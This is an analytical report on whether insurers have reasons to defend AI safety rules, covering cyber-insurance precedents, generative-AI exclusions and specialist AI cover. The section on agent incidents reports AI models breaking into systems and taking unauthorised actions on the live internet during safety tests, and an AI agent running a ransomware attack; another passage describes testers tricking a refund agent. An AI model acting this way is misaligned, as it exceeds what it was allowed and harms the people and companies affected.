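John Rappaport's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017) is the most favourable of these studies. Smaller American towns commonly buy insurance against lawsuits over police misconduct. Rappaport found that insurers reviewed police departments' rules on the use of force, offered training and sometimes threatened to withdraw cover unless a department changed. The threat is serious for a small town because a single court award could exceed what it can raise in taxes. A few towns have closed their police departments after losing insurance. Large cities mostly pay their own claims, so insurers have much less influence there. Rappaport's interviews cannot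 establish how many shootings or beatings the insurers prevented.

In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that insurers covering company directors against shareholder lawsuits often did nothing that could seriously limit misconduct. One likely reason is that the managers who choose the insurance are the people the insurer would be monitoring. An insurer that demanded to see how the board made its decisions could lose the account to one that did not.

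Employers in the United States can buy insurance against discrimination and harassment claims. Shauhin Talesh (2015) found that these insurers' advice focused mostly on avoiding lawsuits and did much less to make workplaces fairer. Such advice may well reduce an insurer's claims, which would look like success in the insurer's results even if employees were treated no better.

### Cyber insurance

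Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and computer failure, and is probably the closest precedent for AI insurance. In both markets, the technology changes quickly, attackers adapt to defences, insurers can't easily see what precautions clients take, and one fault in widely used software can affect thousands of clients at once.

An insurer usually begins with a questionnaire about matters such as backups, staff training and software updates. This is cheap, but it relies on the applicant's honesty and knowledge. In 2020 and 2021, insurers' losses jumped as criminals attacked companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Insurers quickly raised premiums and became much stricter about security. Many began to insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password.

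In 2022, for example, Travelers, a large insurer, asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication. According to Travelers, it did so only for its firewall and not for its servers. The two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy. Other companies presumably read their questionnaires more carefully afterwards, but Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack.

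The number of attacks the new conditions prevented is hard to estimate because cyber insurers tightened their terms for most customers at about the same time. That left researchers without a comparison group like the one Illinois tank owners provided for Michigan's.

American cyber insurers paid out 32.4% of their premiums in claims in 2017, according to figures Trout collected. This loss ratio rose to roughly two-thirds in 2020 and 2021, then returned to about its earlier level.

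The recovery in loss ratios is weak evidence on its own of better security. Suppose an insurer collects $10 million in premiums and pays $7 million in claims, a loss ratio of 70%. If it raises its prices by 75% and its clients suffer exactly as many attacks, the ratio falls to 40%. Trout reports that premiums have since returned to their pre-pandemic level. If so, claims must have fallen too, but insurers could have reduced them by covering less or by making their clients safer.

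Trout blames the surge on Covid-19. People working from home used less secure systems, and criminals exploited public anxiety. Cyber insurers had not considered that a pandemic could affect them, whereas life insurers, who include pandemics in their models, fared fairly well. This explanation is reasonable, but it does little to support cyber insurance as a model for AI. Cyber insurers' prices were wrong for two years because of an event outside their field, and AI is likely to produce similar surprises.

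Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a pessimistic lesson for AI from cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They argue that cyber insurers have not been able to price the security of individual companies accurately, so a company that improves its defences cannot count on a lower premium.

Trout replies that insurers have priced the market as a whole quite well. In 2017 two worldwide attacks caused large insured losses, about $60 million from WannaCry and $3 billion from NotPetya, but the loss ratio that year was lower than before. Among specialist insurers that write the largest and most complicated policies, only about the worst 5% paid out more than they collected between 2015 and 2017, and they usually recovered within a year or two. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused insured losses of between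 $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports found no large increase in premiums.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. By Trout's own rule of thumb, a loss ratio below 40% suggests that insurers are charging too much, and the ratio here is 32.4%. The NotPetya figure also includes large claims on ordinary property policies. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance, and its insurers argued for years that an exclusion for acts of war applied. Losses like Merck's barely affected cyber insurers' results. They are an early version of the silent AI cover problem, in which a policy turns out to cover a new risk it does not mention. Trout also acknowledges that part of cyber insurers' profits comes from exclusions and low limits on catastrophic losses.

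The two sides are partly talking about different things, and Trout accepts that good overall results reveal little about the price each client pays. Suppose an insurer charges two companies $20,000 each. One has poor security and an expected loss of $18,000 a year, while the other has good security and an expected loss of $2,000. The insurer expects to pay out $20,000 of the $40,000 it collects, a healthy loss ratio of 50%. But neither company would lower its premium by improving its security, and the careful one might reasonably stop buying insurance.

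An insurer needs much less information to set conditions of cover than to set prices. If multi-factor authentication costs each of two companies $3,000 a year and reduces their average expected loss from $10,000 to $6,000, the insurer can require it from both without knowing which one is careless. Insurers can therefore make clients safer without measuring each client's risk exactly, which is the best answer to Schwarcz and Wolff.

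Whether insurance makes clients safer depends on insurers checking compliance and being willing to turn business away. In 2025 the insurance broker Aon described the cyber market as still favorable to buyers, which makes it harder for insurers to insist on expensive safeguards. An AI insurer would also have to know which safeguards work. Long before insurers took an interest, security engineers agreed that stolen passwords were a common way into a company. No precaution against an AI agent exceeding its instructions is as cheap and well tested as the precautions against stolen passwords.

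When a client reports a cyberattack, the insurer often supplies a lawyer, who then hires the technical investigators. This helps keep the findings out of court, because American law protects much of what is said and written to prepare for a lawsuit. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people involved in such investigations and found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client, and sometimes not to write a report at all. Trout considers this kind of legal manoeuvring the worst way regulation by insurance can fail.

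An insurer whose lawyers discourage written reports will also struggle to learn which defence failed. Boiler insurers, by contrast, learned from each explosion and changed their inspections. Talesh and Bryan Cunningham (2021) found that cyber insurers were increasingly using data and technology to sell and price policies, but that this had only a small and largely symbolic effect on how they behaved.

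The best-known dispute between cyber insurers and governments was over ransom payments. In January 2021 Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that insurers were funding organised crime. The Association of British Insurers defended covering ransoms. In May that year AXA said it would stop selling policies in France that reimbursed ransoms, after French officials had criticised the practice. France let insurers keep reimbursing ransoms, but a law that took effect in 2023 requires victims to file a complaint with the authorities within 72 hours to be able to claim.

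An insurer's interest in this dispute differs from the public's. If the ransom is $500,000 and rebuilding the client's systems would cost $2 million, the insurer saves $1.5 million by paying, although the money helps the criminals attack somebody else. Insurers as a group might gain from a ban on ransom payments if it made ransomware unprofitable, but each would first have to give up the cheaper option in its own cases.

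Rules on reporting cyberattacks ought to be easier for insurers to support. A law Congress passed in 2022 will require companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious attacks to the federal government. Wider reporting could give insurers some of the evidence that their lawyers keep out of writing. It is unclear how much insurers did to get the law passed. Those with the most claims data have a reason to be lukewarm, because published reports would help smaller rivals catch up.

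### When insurers made people safer

Insurers did best when they could observe the risk directly. An owner can hardly disguise the age and material of a fuel tank, and the plug-in device recorded every hard stop. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers the country's reactors, inspects each site and adjusts its premium accordingly. According to Trout, the pool's ratings agree reasonably well with those of the government regulator and with a private industry safety index. This shows that the pool can recognise a safe reactor, but not that its surcharges make reactors safer. The pool has relatively few sites to inspect, and each could cause an enormous loss. A cyber insurer with thousands of small clients cannot afford to inspect them all, so it sends a questionnaire.

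Liability law also mattered. Tank owners had to clean up leaks however careful they had been, so their insurers had little to gain from legal tactics. Employers and hacked companies could often avoid paying by hiring better lawyers or keeping fewer written records, and their insurers helped them do so.

The best results also came from changing the terms for people who were already insured. Michigan's tank owners moved from a flat fee to a price based on risk, and the monitored drivers were insured before and after the device was installed. Where the law simply made uninsured drivers buy ordinary policies, the evidence suggests that they became, if anything, more dangerous. A law that made AI companies buy insurance without anyone checking on them could have the same effect.

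### Safer customers and political support

The tank insurers were good at reducing leaks, but this gave them little reason to defend the federal standards for tanks. If the government had dropped its rules on rust, the insurers could have kept charging ten times as much for an old single-walled tank as for a new double-walled one. An insurer that is good at regulating its customers therefore has less reason to fight for public regulation.

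The insurers had a large stake in the public funds, which took away their customers. Yet Michigan closed its fund because the public opposed a higher fuel tax, and more than thirty states still had funds in 2009. Filling station owners had won the funds by protesting in the 1980s and had reason to keep the cheap cover they provided. The owners look much more like a constituency than the insurers do, but leaks were more common under the funds.

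Monitoring can give an insurer a reason to oppose rules that require it to share data. Jin and Vasserman calculated that if the car insurer had to share its driving data with competitors, it would offer smaller rewards for being monitored, fewer drivers would agree to it, and customers as a group would be worse off. An AI insurer that had spent heavily on monitoring its clients' systems could make the same argument, possibly correctly, against a law that required it to publish what it had learned.

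Insurers' political support for safety requirements does not depend on a proven safety effect. Car insurers fought for air bags for two decades without knowing whether their total claims would fall.

The German building insurers charged less than the companies that replaced them and spent far more on preventing fires, yet they did not fight hard to keep their monopolies. *L'abolition des monopoles d'assurances immobilières en Allemagne* explains why. Most of the monopolies knew that another public insurer would buy them, so their survival was not at stake. They also had no association of their own and relied on a general association of public insurers, which had wider interests. The householders who ended up paying 50% more were not organised.

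## What insurers now exclude and what they now cover

Unlike Michigan's tank insurers, who knew what they were insuring, most insurers that would have to pay for an AI accident today never decided to cover one. They sold ordinary policies to businesses that later started using AI, and so they now provide what is called silent AI cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers hold is silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. CSIS gives a similar figure for AI agents, taken from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Three of the study's co-authors work for Aon, so both figures probably come from the same estimate.

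An AI accident could fall under any of several ordinary policies, and the National Law Review explains how an insurer might dispute each. A general liability policy pays for accidental injury and damage, and for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The insurer could argue that an AI system's mistake was not an accident. Errors and omissions (E&O) cover pays for professional mistakes, but the insurer could argue that relying on an AI system's output is not professional work. Directors and officers (D&O) cover protects executives against claims such as shareholder lawsuits, perhaps over a biased algorithm that the board ignored. Cyber policies may pay when an AI system leaks data, although insurers have begun to exclude problems such as biased or manipulated models.

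Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker that CSIS quotes, said in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risk. Such an insurer could lose a lot of money if a government dropped a safety rule, and would not know it had a reason to object.

### The new exclusions

ISO, which grades towns on fire protection, also writes the standard policy wording that most American insurers use. In July 2025 it published forms that let an insurer remove generative AI from a policy, with effect from January 2026. There are three versions:

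- **CG 40 47** removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy.
- **CG 40 48** removes only personal and advertising injury, so the insurer would still pay if AI advice physically hurt somebody.
- **CG 35 08** removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate part of the cover, which insures a company's products and finished work.

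Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, excludes coverage for injuries "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". CG 35 08 uses the same definition. The word "responses" makes the definition broad, because a program that answers a loan application with yes or no arguably creates a response, though few people would call it generative.

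Joseph Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, told The Insurer (2025) that companies have used AI for decades, but that several Verisk customers thought generative AI carried unique risks. Verisk says it based its definition of generative AI on those of government sources and insurance regulators, but The Insurer could not find an official definition that closely resembled it.

The phrase "arising out of" matters just as much. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one cost estimate on a job. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could apply CG 40 47 to the claim, however small a part AI played.

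Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for its D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. The wording, reprinted by My Construction Expert, bars coverage for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. It also bars coverage for claims that a company failed to notice AI content made by someone else, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

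### Permission to exclude

American insurers generally need a state regulator's permission to use new wording in an ordinary business policy. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

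*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), from Big “I”, the trade association for independent insurance agents, reports that Insuraviews, a company that collects insurers' filings, found an approval rate of only about 41% between January and late April. The two figures may not conflict, because Insuraviews counted refusals at under 1%, and regulators had presumably not yet decided on most of the rest. Of the requests they had decided, they had approved about 98%. They refused requests mostly because the wording was too broad, generative AI was poorly defined, or the request conflicted with new state AI laws.

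CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions up to the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. These are records of forms, not of insurers or policies. If each record is one form in one state, an insurer that filed all six of ISO's standard forms in the 49 states and Washington, D.C., would create 300 records, and fourteen such insurers could account for the total. Insuraviews found that seven insurers made over 60% of the filings it studied, with Liberty Mutual and AXA together making almost 28%.

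An insurer may add a form to its policies once the form is "in force". Insurers often file forms early to keep the option open, so Big "I" calls them a "back-pocket tool". aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator that claims from generative AI would "likely increase over time" but that it had no plans to use its exclusion. An AIG spokesman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Great American also sought permission for an exclusion.

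Nobody seems to have counted the policies that contain an exclusion. Lam said in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting ISO's forms. *What construction companies should know*, by the broker Gallagher, says CG 40 47 is "beginning to appear" on policies. *Policyholder Playbook*, by Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises policyholders, quotes a different exclusion from an actual policy. State filings also leave out much of the specialist market, including most of Lloyd's business in the United States, because those insurers can usually change their wording without approval.

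George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would use ISO's exclusions immediately, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. By its own statement, AIG is already a large exception, and Testudo sells the cover businesses would need if he were right.

Customers may also stop insurers from using the forms. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer did so. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh works for the buyers and earns money when they can find cover, so its campaign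 aims to keep AI insured and is not directly about safety. But if it succeeds, insurers will keep more AI risk and have more to lose when that risk rises.

### One false accusation, several policies

In another invented case, a furniture shop's chatbot falsely tells customers that the owner of a rival shop was convicted of fraud. The rival loses $900,000 in sales and sues. In a similar real case, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $110 million because Google's AI search summary wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

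| Wording | Policy it changes | Would the insurer pay for the furniture shop? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI exclusion | General liability | Probably, as defamation |
| CG 40 47 | General liability | No |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | No |
| CG 35 08 | Products and finished work | No, but this part never covered defamation |
| Berkley's absolute exclusion | D&O, E&O and fiduciary | No, but a separate general liability policy might |
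| Testudo's AI policy | Sold separately | Yes, up to its limit |

Google would have difficulty claiming for defamation under a standard general liability policy even without an AI exclusion, because the policy already excludes defamation claims against internet search companies. An AI developer and a shop that uses its system may therefore have quite different cover for the same false statement.

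If the chatbot had instead told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes had put her in hospital, CG 40 47 would still exclude the claim, but CG 40 48 would not.

Suppose that a salesman at the furniture shop also repeated the accusation by email. Courts generally read exclusions narrowly, and an insurer may have to defend a lawsuit that combines AI and other allegations, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*. The insurer might therefore have to pay for the shop's lawyer, even though the chatbot made the accusation first. The exclusion that Haynes Boone quotes is meant to prevent this by excluding defence costs as well as damages in any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI.

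The word "alleged" could also exclude claims against companies that did not use AI. If an employee wrote the accusation and the rival wrongly blamed a chatbot, Berkley's wording would give the insurer an argument for refusing an E&O claim. No leading court case has yet settled how far any of these exclusions reach.

### Why insurers want the option to leave

Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, one of their co-authors, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not a mistake by one provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Insurers usually spread risk by insuring more companies, but that would make such a loss larger if the new customers used the same model.

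Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but AI has no useful claims history. According to CSIS, losses so far range from Air Canada's C$812 to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the AI developer Anthropic, so an average would mean very little. The record also goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, the oldest claims in a three-year record would involve agents that could complete only tasks about 1/500 as long as those current agents can.

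Insurers know little about how their clients control AI risk. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, surveyed 144 people in the market. It warned that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, since insurers often do not know whether a client uses AI at all. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions of different people, but the underwriters do seem too confident.

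An exclusion solves all three problems cheaply, because an insurer needs no data to refuse a risk.

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published what became insurers' standard checklist for deciding whether they can insure a risk. Under its nine criteria, insurers consider whether losses happen at random, how large the worst possible loss and the average loss are, how often losses occur, and whether the client knows much more about the risk than they do. They also consider whether they can charge an adequate premium, whether buyers will accept the policy limits, and whether the insurance is legal and consistent with public policy.

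In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied the checklist to generative AI. CSIS summarizes the result in two inconsistent ways. In one, AI fails three criteria (including average loss), struggles on five and passes one. In the other, it fails three (including loss frequency) and is at risk on the other six. In both, the remaining two failures are the largest possible loss, which is the shared-model problem, and the client's superior knowledge, which is the problem of unseen controls.

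A failure on this checklist suggests that insurers will offer low limits and avoid covering the largest disasters, but they may still sell some insurance. Terrorism and nuclear accidents can also cause enormous losses, and insurers cover both with the government's help.

CSIS also reproduces a grid, which the Geneva Association adapted from Aon, of 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance. Cover is available in 13 of the 112 cells and limited in 9, and the other 90, or 80%, are marked "excluded". The 80% figure overstates the gap, because a company needs only one policy to cover each risk. For example, a cyber policy doesn't need to cover a discriminatory hiring decision if an employment policy already does. The grid is more useful for showing that some AI risks have no cover under any of the eight.

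### What specialists sell

Several companies sell affirmative AI cover, meaning a policy or clause that expressly insures AI losses. They define the loss in different ways.

| Seller | What it covers | Who pays the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI tool that performs worse than an agreed standard | Munich Re, a reinsurer |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false output and regulatory violations | Lloyd's insurers, including Chaucer and Axis |
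| Testudo | Claims against businesses that use other companies' generative AI | Lloyd's insurers |
| CFC | AI wording added to seven of its existing products in June 2026 | Mainly Lloyd's insurers |
| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | Insurers that include Lloyd's backers |

Munich Re introduced its aiSure product in 2018. Suppose a bank uses an AI tool to screen 50,000 mortgage applications and agrees with Munich Re that the tool should be right 97% of the time. If the tool is right only 94% of the time, it makes 1,500 more mistakes than agreed. At $300 for each extra mistake, the policy pays the bank $450,000, and nobody has to sue or prove negligence. The insurer has a strong reason to test the tool before selling the policy. But this measure works only for a tool with a narrow job and a clear right answer. An agent that breaks into somebody else's computer could still have an excellent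 accuracy score.

Testudo's policy is closer to ordinary liability insurance. It covers defamation, copyright infringement, injury, damage, leaked data and financial losses from AI errors. It is a claims-made policy, so it pays for claims that arrive while the policy is running. Before its launch, Testudo promised not to carry out "invasive, time-consuming audits". Customers will like this, but it leaves Testudo less able to make them safer. Testudo also said that it would not yet insure companies that build or modify generative AI systems. Companies that only use these systems are probably easier to sell to than to inspect. AXA XL, by contrast, sells a clause in its cyber policy only to companies that run their own generative models, not to those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

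Coverage limits are small. Armilla offers up to $25 million per client, while Munich Re and AIUC offer up to $50 million. PYMNTS reports that limits across the market range from $2 million to $50 million, with premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers share incident data and develop standards together. AIUC would benefit if that happened. They advise insurers to exclude risks that are uninsurable for now, such as losses from a failure at the company supplying the model, which is the disaster that most worries insurers.

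Several of these sellers do not pay claims with their own money. Armilla is a managing general agent, a business that chooses customers, sets prices and issues policies on behalf of other insurers. Suppose such an agent sells $20 million of AI policies a year and keeps 15% as commission. If a government then drops a safety rule and claims rise by $8 million, the insurers behind the agent lose the $8 million, while the agent keeps its $3 million. Many agents have some stake in the result because they also receive a share of any profit, and insurers may stop backing an agent that loses them money. But the start-ups that understand AI best still have less at risk than the insurers behind them, which mostly insure other things, such as ships and buildings.

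### From a safety test to a price

AIUC combines its insurance with a safety standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, which sets requirements for areas such as security, reliability and accountability. An outside auditor checks whether a company meets them, and the process includes technical tests of the agent. Trout and colleagues describe how an insurer could use the results to price its cover. The insurer would consult the audit report when deciding whether to offer cover, use the agent's test scores in place of the missing claims history, and charge less when a company has particular safeguards. They present these steps mostly as recommendations, so insurers may not yet follow them.

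In a hypothetical example, a shop uses an agent to approve refunds. Testers try 2,000 times to trick it into paying a refund it should refuse, and they succeed 12 times. The insurer expects 5,000 real attempts a year, so it expects 30 successes at $400 each, or $12,000 of claims. If it wants claims to be 60% of premiums, it charges $20,000. The shop then requires a human to approve unusual refunds, and the testers succeed only twice. The same calculation now gives a premium of about $3,300, so the shop has a good reason to keep the human approval.

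The price is a rough estimate. With two successes in 2,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth of the measured rate to more than three times as high, which would put the right premium between roughly $400 and $12,000. More testing would narrow that range, but it would not account for the tricks that real fraudsters may find and the testers missed, or for the possibility that the shop may replace the underlying model the month after the audit.

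AIUC created the AIUC-1 standard and also sells the insurance that rewards companies for meeting it. It has a reason to keep the standard strict, because its backers pay when a certified agent causes a loss, but also a reason to let customers pass, because a company that fails does not buy a policy. Although AIUC led their study, Trout and colleagues give the job of maintaining standards and accrediting auditors to advisory bodies and firms that model risk, with Underwriters Laboratories as the example. AIUC-1 would fit that description better if a separate body controlled it. Several insurers could then sit on its councils, as fire underwriters did at Underwriters Laboratories, and a single company would find it harder to relax a requirement to win business.

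There seems to be no published comparison of losses from certified and uncertified agents, and a convincing one will take years. If one uncertified agent in a hundred causes a serious loss each year and certification halves that rate, a researcher would need to follow about 4,700 agents of each kind for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The certified companies would probably also be more careful to begin with, like the drivers who volunteered for monitoring.

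### What buyers say they want

The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% said they needed insurance for AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for policies that expressly covered generative AI.

Insurers fund the Geneva Association, and saying in a survey that you would pay more doesn't commit you to paying it. Even if the answers are sincere, 10% more may not be enough. The freight company from the first section pays $30,000 a year for its liability policy, so 10% is $3,000. If the insurer spends two-thirds of that on claims, it can afford a $2 million payment for one company in every thousand each year. The example assumed an accident at one company in every hundred, which would cost ten times as much to cover.

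Trout and colleagues also cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors. They treat this as evidence that insurance would speed up adoption. Faster adoption would benefit the insurers that sell this coverage, so they have an interest in rules that make customers trust AI and an equal interest in opposing rules that make AI expensive to use.

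### How far OpenAI and Anthropic are insured

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount, and CSIS says the company agreed to pay it from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered a captive insurer, which would set aside the company's own money for claims without adding outside capital.

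The biggest AI companies seem to want more cover than insurers will sell. Lewin-Smith told the Wall Street Journal that these companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers that specialise in AI put the companies' possible liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers benefit from high estimates, and they are estimating possible liabilities, not likely ones. But a $300 million policy would cover only 3% of even a $10 billion liability.

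Even a small policy can help a developer by showing investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the company, often by running simulated tests of its AI, and accepted part of its risk. This matters more now that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to go public. Newly listed companies also tend to attract shareholder lawsuits, so insurers that sell them D&O cover will have a direct financial interest in whether a safety failure lowers the share price.

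Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid it in the previous twelve months, and CSIS says other developers use similar terms. Several developers make an exception for copyright and other intellectual property claims and promise to protect their customers against them. If the freight company pays $60,000 a year for the model behind its booking agent, and a fault in that model causes the $2.4 million vaccine loss, the company could recover at most $60,000 from the developer. The freight company and its insurer would bear the rest, or the company alone if the insurer had added an exclusion.

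### After the agent incidents

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took place in July 2026. In August, Meta disclosed a similar break-in by one of its models, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety test runs. None of these incidents did great damage, but Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and so no ready way to make it pay. According to CSIS, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to defend the wider community, and OpenAI had not agreed.

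Many companies may now be unsure whether their insurance covers the actions of a rogue AI agent. A review of the Hugging Face incident, with contributions from about 700 security chiefs, advised companies to check how their cyber and errors and omissions (E&O) policies define a "user". If a policy limits the term to employees and contractors, the insurer may not have to pay for what a rogue agent did.

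ISO confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, six days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the attack cannot have been the reason. In October a Verisk spokeswoman said only that the company was considering them. The incidents seem to have made brokers, investors and journalists pay more attention to the gap, but there is little sign so far that insurers have offered the largest developers much higher limits.

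David Sacks, a venture capitalist who serves on a White House task force on AI, suggested another use for insurance shortly after AI companies made a voluntary agreement on safety controls. He proposed that if staff report a safety problem internally under that agreement, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to deny the company's executives D&O cover. Executives would then have a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage reports, much as lawyers for hacked companies discourage investigators from writing things down.

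### Who would lose money if a safety rule went

General insurers hold most of the insured AI risk, nearly all of it silent. Exclusions affect the first test, whether insurers would lose money if a safety rule were repealed, even where nobody has used them. Suppose a repeal raises a general insurer's AI claims by $20 million a year. Its one-year policies renew evenly through the year, so they have six months left on average. If it already has permission to exclude AI, it adds the exclusion at each renewal and loses about $10 million. If it first has to wait six months for permission, policies renewed during the wait run for another year without the exclusion, and it loses about $20 million. Having permission already halves the insurer's financial reason to fight the repeal. It could raise prices at renewal instead, but it would have to guess how many more claims to expect.

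Brokers could make it harder for insurers to avoid AI risk if they persuade them not to use the exclusions. Regulators could also limit what insurers exclude by refusing broad wording, as a few states have.

The specialist insurers know they hold AI risk and would probably support rules that make that risk easier to measure. But their coverage limits are low, their backers have other business, and they need AI companies as customers. AI developers keep most of their own risk, and a safety rule would restrict them.

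Cyber insurers have a better reason to care about AI safety, because they pay when a client is hacked, whether or not the client uses AI. In July the security company Sysdig documented a ransomware attack in which a person chose the victim and an AI agent did the rest. The broker Gallagher Re estimates that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk, points out that attackers used to need a team, whose cost limited how many victims were worth attacking. If AI removes that cost, small businesses that weren't worth attacking before become targets.

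Cyber insurers would struggle to exclude attacks that use AI, because victims rarely know what tools the attacker used and a policy with that exclusion would soon be hard to sell. The Financial Times has reported that some insurers want to cap AI losses in cyber policies. Few cyber insurers' customers are AI developers, so these insurers are as free to criticise developers as State Farm was to fight carmakers.

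If the government dropped a rule requiring developers to stop their models from helping hackers, cyber insurers would lose money only until they could raise their prices. That might take more than a year, because the cyber insurance market favoured buyers in 2025.

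## What insurers have lobbied for on AI so far

American insurers, agents and brokers have often lobbied legislators on AI since 2025, mostly about the AI that insurers themselves use to set prices, detect fraud and handle claims. An insurer that tries to protect its own pricing software from regulators is acting like any other regulated company, so this lobbying is little evidence of whether insurers would defend safety rules for other companies. Insurers' only sustained lobbying on AI that other companies build concerns driverless cars.

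Two trade associations do most of the insurers' lobbying. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) has more than 1,300 members, which write 53% of American car insurance and 61% of home insurance. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) says its members have 67% of the property and casualty market, which includes cars, buildings and business liability.

NAMIC's *2026 National State Advocacy Agenda* (2026) lists 19 priorities for lobbying in the states, including limiting lawsuits, opposing efforts to lift caps on damages, supporting laws against distracted driving, and defending insurers' own use of AI. None concerns the safety of AI products that policyholders build or use. NAMIC does not present the list as complete, but its board chose these priorities as the most important.

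### Rules on insurers' own AI

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI for ten years. This threatened state rules on every company that builds or uses AI, so it was a fair test of whether insurers would defend such rules. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Industry Rejects Proposed Moratorium on State Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025) reported objections from insurance agents, a council of insurance technology companies, state insurance regulators and state legislators who specialise in insurance. Despite its headline, it reported none from a general association of insurers. Agents earn commission and do not pay claims, and regulators supervise insurers, so neither group's objections show that insurers opposed the bill.

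The agents' association, PIA, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 June. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *PIA urges Senate to reject 10-Year moratorium on state AI regulation* (2025), PIA argued that states had regulated insurance successfully for over a century and could respond quickly to new technology. The regulators' association, NAIC, objected that the bill's broad definition of AI might cover the spreadsheets insurers use for routine calculations.

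NAIC also expected legal uncertainty. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law does not override a state insurance law unless the federal law specifically concerns insurance. States might therefore have kept their rules on insurers' AI while losing their other AI rules, but this would have been unclear until a court decided.

Both the agents and the regulators told the Senate it could instead keep the freeze and exempt insurance. That would have satisfied them even though the freeze would still have blocked laws such as California's reporting requirement for major AI companies. They were defending state control of insurance, and any benefit to AI safety was incidental.

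The Senate removed the freeze in July by 99 votes to 1, but Congress kept returning to the idea. NAIC wrote to congressional leaders again on 4 December, according to CollisionWeek's *State Insurance Regulators Oppose Federal AI Moratorium, Cite Risk to Claims Operations* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) repeated the regulators' case in March. In April the insurance legislators' council, NCOIL (2026), adopted a resolution encouraging states to regulate insurers' AI through broad principles.

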